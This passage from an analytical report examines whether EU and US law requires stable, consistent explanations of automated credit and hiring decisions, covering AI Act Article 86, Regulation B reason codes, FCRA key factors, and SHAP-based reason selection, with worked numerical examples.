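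Article 86 could be far more useful to a job applicant. The GDPR right may not apply if a recruiter considers an AI ranking before rejecting her, because software alone did not make the decision. Neither of the two directives covers ordinary hiring.

The explanation has to cover the decision, not just the model's output. The loan officer may have refused Maria because of her score and because her job contract ends in three months. A SHAP calculation for the score would leave out the contract if the model does not use it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) makes a related argument about credit scoring. It argues that the usual methods for generating explanations are inadequate and that "explanation" should be interpreted broadly, so that it can include the legal rationale for a decision.

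The plural "main elements" can also make explanations more stable. In the linear example, Maria lost 12.00 points for low savings and 11.99 for low income. If savings are a main element of her refusal, so is income, and a letter that names only one of them is incomplete. The same is true for Jonas, so two complete letters would name both factors and agree without any rule about stability. This works for near-ties, but not when the model really does treat the two applicants differently, as the scorecard does.

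A person who gets a poor explanation has few remedies. She can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The AI Act's own list of fines for deployers does not include Article 86, and Wendehorst and Dorffner discuss whether Austria has to create a separate penalty. They add that anyone who sues for damages must have suffered a loss, which will mostly be a reduced chance of challenging the decision. Maria would find it hard to show such a loss if her only objection were that Jonas had received different reasons.

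### Whether Article 86 already applies

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but days earlier Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of them. The Commission had proposed it together with the GDPR amendments that are still under negotiation. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes how the legislators separated the AI part and fast-tracked it. The main reasons given in Recital 40 are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

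| Provision | Chapter | Annex III systems | AI in Annex I products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(1) and (2): which systems are high-risk | III, Section 1 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 11, 13, 14 and 15: documentation, instructions, oversight, robustness | III, Section 2 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26: deployers' duties, including notice that a system is in use | III, Section 3 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
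| Article 86: explanation for the affected person | IX, Section 4 | 2 August 2026 | Not covered |

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The amended Article 113, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and keeps the general application date. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to the consolidated text on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*. Two law firms, White & Case and Cuatrecasas (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), also describe the postponement as confined to Chapter III, but neither discusses what this means for Article 86.

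Article 86 might not apply to any decisions yet. It covers decisions based on a high-risk AI system, and the rule that makes credit-scoring systems high-risk, Article 6(2), does not apply until December 2027. Maria could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, so she does not need Article 6 to know which systems it covers.

The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. For high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before "the date of application of Chapter III", the AI Act applies to operators only if someone significantly changes the system's design on or after that date. For credit scoring, the date is presumably 2 December 2027. Every scoring system now in use predates it, so on a literal reading no bank owes Maria an explanation under Article 86 today.

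One argument against the literal reading is that it would also free these operators from rules unrelated to high-risk systems, which the legislators are very unlikely to have wanted. Another is that recital 39 describes the grace period as extra time for providers, whereas Article 86 binds deployers. But Article 111(2) uses the term "operators", which the AI Act defines to include deployers, and a recital cannot override an article. Even if Article 111(2) covers only the high-risk rules, Article 86 is one of them. For now, Maria should rely on the GDPR or her country's credit law.

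The grace period could also last much longer than the postponement. According to recital 39, a provider that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market may keep selling the same type and model under the old conditions as long as the design stays the same. If a software company launches a scoring product in November 2027, a bank that buys it unchanged in 2030 might still owe its customers no explanation under Article 86. Banks retrain their models regularly, and it is not clear when retraining becomes a significant change in design. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

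Even if Article 86 applies now, people may not know that they have anything to ask about. Article 26(11) obliges deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is used in decisions about them, but it belongs to the part of Chapter III that is postponed until December 2027. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that someone with objective grounds for suspicion can expect the organization to give some account of how it decided. Common use of such systems in a sector could be one of those grounds.

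### Does Article 15 cover explanations?

The wording of Article 15 comes closest to a stability requirement. It requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A technical reader could easily take this to cover explanations, because researchers often use "robustness" for what this report calls input stability.

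Article 15 requires consistent performance only in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "throughout their lifecycle" refers to the passage of time. The article would naturally cover a system whose error rate doubles within two years of its launch, but less obviously one that scores Maria and Jonas correctly and gives them different reasons. Recital 37 of the amending regulation also lists "poor robustness or accuracy" and "a lack of transparency" as separate risks of AI.

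The example does not fit resilience to errors well either, because it contains no error. Jonas really does have ten euros more. The example would fit better if a clerk had mistyped Maria's savings as €3,010 and that had changed the main reason in her letter.

Whether Article 15 covers even that case may depend on how the bank obtains its explanations. The AI Act's definition of an AI system lists "content" as a possible output, alongside predictions and decisions, and the Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose. If the software company sells a system that produces both a score and a list of reasons, the reasons are arguably an output, and producing them is part of the purpose. Reasons that change with a typing error would then be a robustness problem, and the company would be responsible for it. If the bank buys only the score and runs SHAP itself, the reasons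 come from the bank's own tool, and the company's duty does not extend to them. It is unsatisfying that the answer depends on how the product is packaged, but this is normal in product safety law.

Even on the broad reading, the company must ensure only an "appropriate" level of robustness. Article 15 sets no threshold, so someone would have to decide the maximum acceptable value for a ratio like the one Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed.

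### Stability as a means to an end

Even if the wording contains no stability duty, the purpose may imply one. Recital 171 says that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. Suppose Maria finds that the bank recorded her savings as €3,000 when she had €3,010. She has the figure corrected and asks for a new decision. The bank refuses her again, but now the main reason is her income, which has not changed. She had prepared to argue about her savings and has to start again, so an explanation that changes this easily gives her a poor basis for contesting the decision.

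A complete first letter would have named both factors and spared her the trouble. If the change came from a random draw in the software, she can object that the explanation was unreliable from the start. Under the scorecard, the ten euros do matter, so an accurate second letter might have to give a different reason.

BEUC also argues from purpose and calls for broad duties under Article 86. It points out that the GDPR and Article 86 share the word "meaningful", and concludes that the CJEU's judgment on explanations in case C-203/22 should guide both. In its view, the explanation must enable consumers to recognize possible breaches of the AI Act, including biased data, poor validation and a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to the authority. BEUC also wants deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they think they owe no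 explanation.

BEUC reads a lot into "the main elements of the decision taken". The bank's letter can list which of Maria's data counted against her, but the quality of the model's training data is hardly an element of her refusal. Even with this generous reading, the consistency BEUC asks for is record consistency, not input stability. It says consumers should not get "fragmented or contradictory information" depending on which law they invoke. If Maria asks under the GDPR in March and under the AI Act in May, the bank should give her the same account both times.

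Sovrano and colleagues find a stability duty. A legal expert among the authors read the provisions literally, then in context, using case law, regulators' views and scholarship. The expert grouped the requirements by who receives the explanation and when, and by what it covers. The authors then translated the requirements into technical properties and marked each property as required, preferable, partly required or not required.

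| Property | Article 86 | Articles 13–14 | Article 11 and Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only factors that mattered | Required | Preferable | Required |
| Leaves out no factor that mattered | Required | Required | Required |
| Covers the model's full rationale | Not required | Required, within reason | Required |
| Similar cases get similar explanations | Required | Required | Required |
| Resists deliberate manipulation | Partly required | Required | Required |
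| Mentions few factors | Required | Not required | Not required |

Much of this is plausible, since an applicant needs a short letter while an authority needs the details. But the paper marks stability as required in every column without identifying the words in each article that require it. It says that properties are marked "not specified" where the law is silent, yet it marks stability as required under Article 86, which does not mention it. The paper presumably infers the requirement from the purpose of explanations, which is a respectable way to interpret EU law. This is still one expert's inference, and other lawyers could start from the same purpose and conclude that the law requires accuracy and completeness instead.

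The researchers then scored ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on each property, giving SHAP 4 for stability and LIME 1. They used ChatGPT to draft the scores, then checked the drafts against the literature and changed every score. The paper describes no use of ChatGPT in the legal coding.

The reasons behind the scores are a bigger problem. The paper defines stability as input stability, but several scores rest on something else:

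| Method | Stability score | Reason given | Property it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4 | Usually stable for a fixed model and input | Rerun reproducibility |
| LIME | 1 | Extremely sensitive to sampling | Rerun reproducibility |
| DiCE, which generates counterfactuals | 1 | Counterfactuals change between runs | Rerun reproducibility |

A method can give Maria the same reasons every time and still give Jonas different ones, as the exact SHAP calculation does in the linear example. SHAP's score of 4 is therefore little evidence that it meets the requirement in the paper's table. The score is also generous for versions of SHAP that use random samples, since Hwang and colleagues found that reruns gave contradictory results.

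The authors combine the scores into one number per article. They divide each score by 5, take a weighted average within each of three groups of properties (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), and average the three results. If $q_s$ is a method's rescaled score on property $s$, and $\lambda_s$ is 1 for a required property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partly required one, the result for a group is

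$$w = \frac{\sum_s \lambda_s\, q_s}{\sum_s \lambda_s}.$$

For Article 86, SHAP ranks first with 0.80. Anchors, a method that explains a decision with a short if-then rule, ranks second with 0.68. It has the lowest possible score for stability and a robustness result of (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33, but its 0.70 for faithfulness and maximum 1.00 for brevity offset this. If stability were mandatory, brevity could not compensate for its absence. A bank that excluded every method scoring below 3 for stability would have to drop five of the ten, including LIME, Anchors and DiCE.

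The authors tested their ranking by shifting the weights by up to 0.2, and the order of the methods did not change. This test varies only how much each requirement counts. It does not show how the ranking would change if the legal expert had been wrong about stability, or if the stability scores had measured reactions to small input changes. The authors warn that a high score does not prove compliance, and they present the scores as a help in choosing between methods. The scores are reasonable for that purpose, but only the legal coding is evidence of what the AI Act requires.

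### Papers that treat the duty as settled

Some technical papers assert a duty to give consistent explanations without making a legal argument for it. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states that high-risk systems "must provide explanations that are consistent and auditable", but cites the AI Act as a whole rather than a particular article. The paper, by researchers at the software company Workday, measures how often small edits to a text change the word that an explanation ranks as most important. It then recommends large language models to organizations that face audits, partly because of this supposed duty. The Act's text contains no such requirement, and an organization that followed the advice could spend a lot of money trying to meet it.

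*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) wrongly describes Article 13 as requiring explanations that let people understand and contest decisions. Article 13 covers what the software company tells the bank, and the right that helps Maria contest a decision is in Article 86. The paper also gives August 2026 as the expected start of full enforcement, which was correct when the paper appeared in May but out of date by the end of July.

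Auditors may already expect more stability from explanations than the law requires. Zhang and colleagues report that auditors objected to explanations in human-resources triage and financial compliance screening because correcting a typo significantly changed the reason given for a risk flag. Auditors can object to this even if no statute requires stable explanations, because a reason that depends on a typo is hard to believe.

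### Standards and guidelines

Technical standards could add the test of explanation stability that the AI Act lacks. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has officially published, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A standard on transparency or robustness could, for example, require providers to alter sample applications slightly, measure how much the explanations change, and report the result or keep it below a limit. Providers may comply in another way, but without the presumption they must show that their method is good enough, so many would probably run the test.

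White & Case noted in summer 2026 that many of the standards and guidelines for high-risk systems were still in development. The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start only once these were available, but Cuatrecasas reports that the Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Providers will therefore have to comply from December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

For high-risk systems, the presumption covers only the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which include Articles 11 and 13 to 15. It does not extend to Article 86. A standard could therefore lead the software company to test its explanations for stability, but the bank could not cite that standard as proof that Maria's letter was clear and meaningful.

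Guidelines could fill that gap. The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to issue them on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, among other subjects. Article 86 is not listed, but the list is open, so the Commission could add it. BEUC has asked for guidelines on Article 86 and wants the EU to consider changing the law if they are not enough. Guidelines would not bind the CJEU, but a bank deciding what to write to Maria would have more guidance than the phrase "main elements".

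## Reasons for credit denials in US law

A US lender that turned Maria down would owe her reasons whether a model or an employee had made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age, and requires them to explain every adverse action. That covers refusing credit, closing an account and worsening its terms, unless the change applies to nearly all accounts of the same kind. Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. The official commentary on it, published by a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes how a lender can identify the reasons behind a credit score. One can therefore calculate which reasons the law accepts for a given applicant, and check whether they are stable.

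### The contents of an adverse action notice

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must normally do so in writing and either give its reasons or state that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days. The reasons must be "specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". Citing internal standards or saying that the applicant fell short of the passing score is not enough.

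Regulation B does not accept "You did not reach the passing score" as an explanation for a credit denial, because it gives the applicant nothing specific. Yet this explanation would be perfectly stable, since it is true of everyone the model rejects and a small change to an application could change it only by changing the decision.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and must not leave out any that was a principal reason. It must name the actual factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant would not see the connection with creditworthiness. These rules fit the view of Shanklin and colleagues that US law requires faithful explanations, but the rules do not mention similar applicants.

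A notice can be short because the lender does not have to state how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant has not lived at her address long enough. Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, though according to the commentary more than four are "not likely to be helpful".

In some situations the commentary requires lenders to give nearly identical applicants different reasons. Suppose a lender scores each application and has an employee review those that pass. If an applicant fails the score, her reasons must come from the score, but if she passes by one point and the employee refuses her, they must come from the employee's review. Similarly, a lender that automatically refuses minors must give that as the reason to someone who applies the day before she comes of age. If she applies two days later and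 fails the score, the lender must name the factors that lowered it. Giving the same reasons for both applications would break the rule in each example, so Regulation B cannot contain a universal duty of input stability.

The rule supports record consistency more strongly. A lender that waits until the applicant asks for reasons may write them three months after the decision. If it has retrained its model in the meantime and runs the explanation software on the new one, its reasons will describe a model that never assessed the applicant. The rule requires reasons for the action the lender took, so the lender has to keep either the reasons or the old model. An applicant who receives her reasons orally can also have them "confirmed in writing". If the lender reran a random procedure and wrote down different reasons, it would not be confirming the original ones.

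### Key factors under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

Many applicants receive a second list of reasons under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). This requirement applies when a lender bases a refusal at least partly on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. According to the Federal Reserve's summary, a lender that used a credit score in the decision must disclose the score, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered the applicant's score.

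| | ECOA and Regulation B | FCRA |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the explanation | Lenders | Anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers |
| What it explains | The decision | The credit score |
| Number of reasons | No fixed number, but more than four are unlikely to help | Up to four, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them |
| Order | None prescribed | By effect on the score |

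A lender's duties to a rejected applicant can therefore depend on how it got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history. A lender that took this history from a consumer report must identify the company that supplied the report, but the applicant's rights are different if the lender got the history another way. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* lists further notice duties for information from other third parties and from the lender's corporate affiliates.

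Small changes matter more under the FCRA than under ECOA because the FCRA defines key factors as a ranked list, "in the order of their importance". If late payments lower an applicant's score by 31 points and high balances lower it by 30, a trivial change in her balances can reverse their order, and an accurate notice must reverse it too. Under Regulation B, the lender could send the same two reasons in either order.

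An applicant can also get two different lists for one refusal, one of the factors that hurt her credit score (under FCRA) and one of the lender's reasons for refusing her (under ECOA). The commentary warns that disclosing the FCRA factors does not satisfy ECOA. Late payments may be the main reason for her low credit bureau score, while high debt relative to her income is the main reason she failed the lender's own model. Both lists can then be correct, so anyone checking whether a lender's records are consistent should compare each list only with others of the same type.

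### Two accepted methods and one applicant

The commentary describes two methods for choosing the reasons when a lender has used a scoring system. In the first, the lender calculates the average points for each factor among applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark, then names the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. In the second, the lender uses the averages for all applicants instead. A lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar to either of these methods".

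Suppose a lender requires 118 points and refuses an applicant called Ruth. Its scorecard has three factors: utilization (the share of her credit limits she is using), the age of her account, and inquiries (how often lenders have recently requested her file). More points are always better.

| Factor | Ruth's points | Average just above the cutoff | Shortfall, first method | Average of all applicants | Shortfall, second method |
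|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 20 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Account age | 30 | 45 | 15 | 48 | 18 |
| Inquiries | 25 | 35 | 10 | 48 | 23 |
| Total | 75 | 120 | 45 | 146 | 71 |

If the lender reports the two largest shortfalls, the first method gives utilization and account age, and the second gives utilization and inquiries. The results differ because applicants who only just passed also tended to have many inquiries, so Ruth's number of inquiries is not much higher than theirs.

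Now suppose that Ruth applies a day later, when her account has moved into an age band worth 6 more points. Her total rises to 81, and the lender still refuses her. Under the first method, her shortfall on account age drops from 15 to 9, just below the 10 for inquiries, so the method now selects utilization and inquiries. The second method still selects those two, because her shortfall on account age, which drops from 18 to 12, was already smaller than the one on inquiries.

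Regulation B does not require method agreement. The commentary accepts both methods by name, although they disagree about Ruth's second reason, and a third method has to resemble only one of them. Two lenders with the same scorecard could therefore lawfully give her different reasons. The commentary also does not require a lender to use the same method for every applicant. A lender could abuse this by switching methods whenever one produced an awkward reason, although choosing the method based on the applicant's race or sex would be discrimination.

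It is also hard to derive a requirement of input stability from a rule that approves the first method, which replaced one of Ruth's two reasons because her account was a day older. One could object that the commentary approves the method but not necessarily every letter written with it, since the lender must still include every principal reason. Perhaps 15 points and 10 points are both enough to make a factor a principal reason. If the lender named all three factors, Ruth would get the same list under either method and on either day.

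Naming close runners-up therefore helps here, as it does with the "main elements" under Article 86 of the AI Act. But a model with dozens of factors can have a near-tie between the fourth and fifth, and the commentary discourages listing more than four.

Ruth's reasons can change even if neither she nor the scorecard does. The lender may calculate the averages while developing the scorecard or while using it. If it updates them, and the average for inquiries among all applicants has fallen from 48 to 42, Ruth's shortfall on inquiries becomes 17. That is less than the 18 for account age, so the second method now gives account age as her second reason. Freezing the averages would prevent this, but the lender would then compare Ruth with people who applied years ago.

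Applicants also can't rely on the reasons as advice on how to get approved. If Ruth raised both factors from her first letter to the average for people just above the cutoff, she would have 40 + 45 + 25 = 110 points, and the lender would refuse her again. To learn what would get her the loan, she would need a counterfactual explanation, which neither method is designed to produce.

### From SHAP values to reason codes

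A scorecard records how many points each factor earned, but most machine-learning models do not. A lender that uses SHAP to explain such a model has to turn a long list of input contributions into a few reason codes, the standard phrases that appear in the notice. The lender chooses a baseline, groups related inputs, ranks the groups and decides how many to report.

The two methods in the commentary differ only in their baseline. A common version of SHAP fills in the inputs it has not yet revealed with values from a reference group, regardless of the inputs it has revealed. On a scorecard that adds up points, each factor's contribution is the applicant's points minus the group's average for that factor. Ruth's contributions are −20, −15 and −10 if the reference group is people just above the cutoff, and −30, −18 and −23 if it is all applicants. These are the shortfalls in the table with a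 minus sign, so an exact SHAP calculation on such a scorecard reproduces whichever accepted method uses the same group.

The comparison with an average does not work for more complicated models. Suppose a model deducts 30 points only if an applicant has both high utilization and a new account. If such an applicant is compared with one who has neither, SHAP assigns 15 points to each factor. This is a reasonable way to divide the deduction, but the model contains no separate score for utilization that the lender could compare with an average. The commentary lets lenders use methods with "substantially similar" results, but it is unclear what the results should be similar to for such a model. A lender could test its software on a simple scorecard, where the right answer is known, but this would not prove that the software also works on the complicated model.

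How a lender groups inputs can determine whether the notice lists the largest factor. Suppose the model splits utilization into three inputs: the share of her limits that Ruth is using (−8), her total balance (−7) and the number of cards near their limit (−5). If the lender ranks every input separately, account age (−15) and inquiries (−10) come first, and a notice with two reasons omits utilization. If it adds the three together, utilization comes first at −20. A lender that ranked them separately would arguably have omitted a principal reason.

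Broader groups also make reasons more stable, because a shift from Ruth's total balance to the number of cards near their limit no longer changes the letter. A single group called "credit history" would hardly ever change, but it would tell her very little. Regulation B requires specific reasons, which limits how broad a lender can make the groups. Grouping can also hide a factor that considerably lowered an applicant's score. If a high balance takes off 9 points and a recent fall in that balance adds 7, the group totals −2 and probably drops off the list of reasons.

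The lender's last choice is how many reasons to give. If it always gives two, the cutoff falls between the second and third factors. It could instead list every factor with a shortfall of at least 10 points. With that rule, the first method would give Ruth all three factors on the first day but drop account age on the second, when its shortfall is 9. Any cutoff can have this effect, so the lender can only choose one that few applicants are close to, or also list factors that narrowly miss it.

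Random sampling causes a different problem. Hwang and colleagues describe the case of Alice, for whom two SHAP runs had no top-three reason in common. The results of both runs could hardly be substantially similar to those of the same accepted method. A lender using such software may well comply for some applicants and not for others, depending on the random sample. Regulation B does not mention whether reruns must give the same reasons, but reasons that change between runs are hard to defend as accurate.

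### What the CFPB said about complex models

The CFPB addressed these problems in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. Circular 2022-03 concerned models so complex that lenders could not tell why an applicant had been denied. Its main message, quoted in the ABA Banking Journal (2022), is that a lender cannot excuse a failure to give reasons by arguing that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand".

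In a footnote on explanation software, the CFPB (2022) observed that methods applied after the fact only approximate the model. It expected lenders to be able to check how accurate the approximation was, and warned that this "may not be possible with less interpretable models". Read strictly, this could have meant that lenders may not use some models. The footnote covered whether an explanation matches the model, but not whether it matches the explanation for someone else.

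The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to tick the closest item on the CFPB's sample checklist of common reasons, such as an insufficient number of credit references, if it was not the real reason. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation, even if the lender believes that profession predicts income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender may have to name the type of shop or the goods. The circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the credit card company CompuCredit had cut limits partly because customers used pawn shops and nightclubs.

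Instructions like these can make reasons less stable. A creditor can cite "purchasing history" whether the model penalizes spending at pawn shops or at nightclubs, but a specific reason has to differ between the two cases. The circular shows that the CFPB preferred the specific reason, at least where the vague one would conceal why credit was denied.

### After the withdrawal of the circulars

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the agency withdrew many of its guidance documents at once through *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, still listed them as withdrawn in April 2026.

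The withdrawal did not remove the duty to give reasons, because the circulars had never imposed legal requirements of their own. Most of their content repeated rules that remain in place:

| Point in the circulars | Where it stands now |
|---|---|
| Lenders must describe the factors they actually used | Official commentary |
| Lenders must name a factor even if it surprises the applicant | Official commentary |
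| Ticking the closest reason on the sample form is not enough | Appendix C to Regulation B |
| A complex model is no excuse | No separate rule, but § 1002.9 has no exception for complex models |
| Lenders must be able to validate their explanation software | No express rule in § 1002.9 or its commentary |

The last point matters most for unstable explanations. One can still argue that a lender who must give accurate reasons has to check them, but the CFPB no longer has a circular that states this. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in consumer lawsuits. A judge may find the reasoning in them persuasive but does not have to follow it.

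*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of a company that sells risk management tools to mortgage lenders, describes a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 that would hold lenders fully responsible for the reasons that complex models produce. The piece may lead some lenders to believe that the CFPB has reversed course, but the agency's own list of publications, *Recent updates*, contains no such circular. The description closely resembles Circular 2022-03, also from May, so it may be a mix-up. Lenders should not rely on it unless the CFPB's own text can be found.

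Regulation B changed in 2026, but its requirements on reasons for refusals did not. The CFPB published a final rule in April that took effect on 21 July. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the rule removed all references to disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a protected group without any intention to do so. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) describes a second rule, which reduced the data that lenders must collect on small business loans. The commentary on reasons for refusals has the same wording after July as it had in April.

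The first rule could still affect unstable explanations indirectly. ECOA prohibits discrimination in every aspect of a credit transaction, which arguably includes the notice. If a lender's software gave much more erratic reasons to applicants from one ethnic group, those applicants might once have been able to bring a disparate impact claim under Regulation B. The CFPB now says that ECOA allows no such claims, though Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in the federal court for the District of Columbia to have the CFPB's rule set aside.

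### Examinations and court cases

The most relevant official findings on explanation software come from the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025), which describes examinations of auto lenders whose models sometimes had more than a thousand input variables. Examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied, including in how they selected the reasons, and had not checked whether the selection process produced accurate results. The examiners told the lenders to "test and validate the methodologies" behind the reasons. The lenders changed their policies and submitted reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing.

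The CFPB did not name the lenders or give examples of wrong reasons. Its complaint was that nobody had checked the reasons. *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, nevertheless counted the document among the CFPB's clearest directives so far on deriving reasons from machine-learning models. The document is not on the agency's list of withdrawn guidance.

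The examiners did not prescribe a particular test. A lender could start by rerunning the software on the same applications. It could also change the applications slightly to look for suspicious cases, such as a ten-dollar difference that replaces every stated reason. It would then have to examine the model to see whether the actual reasons for the denial had changed. Such a test would flag Ruth's changing letter, even though the letter is correct on both days.

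In the best-known court decision, *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), a car finance company told a refused applicant that his credit references were insufficient. The federal appeals court held that this reason was too vague because it did not reveal what was wrong with the references. The CFPB's 2023 circular cites the case when it explains that notices should help people improve their credit status and have mistakes corrected. Applicants can use that purpose to argue against arbitrary reasons, since nobody can correct a mistake by following a randomly chosen reason. The argument does not help much against a reason that was true when the lender gave it but changed when the applicant's data changed.

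A lawsuit about inconsistent reasons would be easiest to win with two documents that give different reasons for the same refusal. If Ruth's first letter listed her account age and a written confirmation listed her inquiries, the lender would have to explain the difference. Both lists would be defensible if the lender had used one of the two accepted methods for the first letter and the other for the second. But the lender would have to show that it had done so, and a court might still doubt that the second letter confirmed the first.

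Future cases may well come from someone other than the CFPB, which has dropped most of its enforcement actions since February 2025, according to Morgan Lewis. State attorneys general and the federal bank regulators can enforce the law too. The bank regulators have also moved to more flexible guidance on managing model risk, Burlingham notes in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections*. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records in lending decisions can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices, PYMNTS reports. If such a record was a principal reason for a denial, the lender has to name it in the notice, which gives the applicant and the regulator a chance to spot its use.

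## Notice and explanation duties in US hiring law

US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, but no federal law gives rejected job applicants a general right to reasons. Federal law forbids employers from rejecting people because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability, but it does not require employers to state their actual reason unless an applicant sues.

Suppose Nadia applies for a shift supervisor job at a warehouse that uses software to score applicants from 0 to 5. She scores 2.4, below the 3.0 needed for an interview, and receives a two-line rejection. Whether she can learn more depends on who produced the score and where she lives.

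### Background reports and AI-made scores

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies if the warehouse buys a consumer report on Nadia, for example from a company that searches criminal records. The warehouse must first get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must send her a copy and a summary of her rights, so she can dispute errors. If it then rejects her, it must send her a notice that names the company that supplied the report.

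None of these documents has to explain the decision. The notice must state that the reporting company did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it, and the FCRA does not require the employer to supply them. Nadia also would not get the ranked list of key factors that borrowers receive. That list explains credit scores, which the FCRA defines as predictions of credit behaviour, so it does not cover predictions of job performance.

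A January 2026 lawsuit tests whether AI-made applicant scores are consumer reports. Two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose hiring software allegedly gave applicants secret "likelihood of success" scores from 0 to 5, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). The software also labelled people as a "team player" or an "introvert" before any human had seen their applications, according to the case summary in Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company scrapes data from sources such as social media profiles and applicants have no chance to correct mistakes.

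Eightfold asked the court in April to dismiss the case. It argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The applicants can cite the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2024 circular on algorithmic hiring scores, which Built In notes, but the agency withdrew it in May 2025 along with its circulars on credit denials.

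If the applicants win, people like Nadia could see their scores and dispute the data behind them, but they would still have no right to the reasons for a rejection. The FCRA also requires reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of their information. If the software gave Nadia's unchanged application 2.4 on Monday and 3.3 on Tuesday, she could argue that the agency had breached this duty. Her argument would concern the rerun reproducibility of the score, not the stability of an explanation.

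### City and state rules

Some cities and states have added their own duties. They are moving from mandatory bias audits towards disclosure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026).

| Rule | Notice that the employer uses AI | Bias audit | Explanation of one decision | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes | Yes, every year | No | Enforced since July 2023 |
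| Illinois HB 3773 | Yes | No | No | 1 January 2026 |
| California civil rights rules | No | No, but testing can help an employer's defence | No | 1 October 2025 |
| California privacy rules | Yes | No | On request | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes | No | A description of the decision and the software's role; draft rules add reasons | 1 January 2027 |

None of them expressly requires employers to give similar applicants similar explanations.

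New York City's law covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the software within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city which qualifications and characteristics the software will assess, at least ten business days before using it.

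The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. The audit covers only outcomes for groups, so it would not reveal explanation software that picks its reasons at random.

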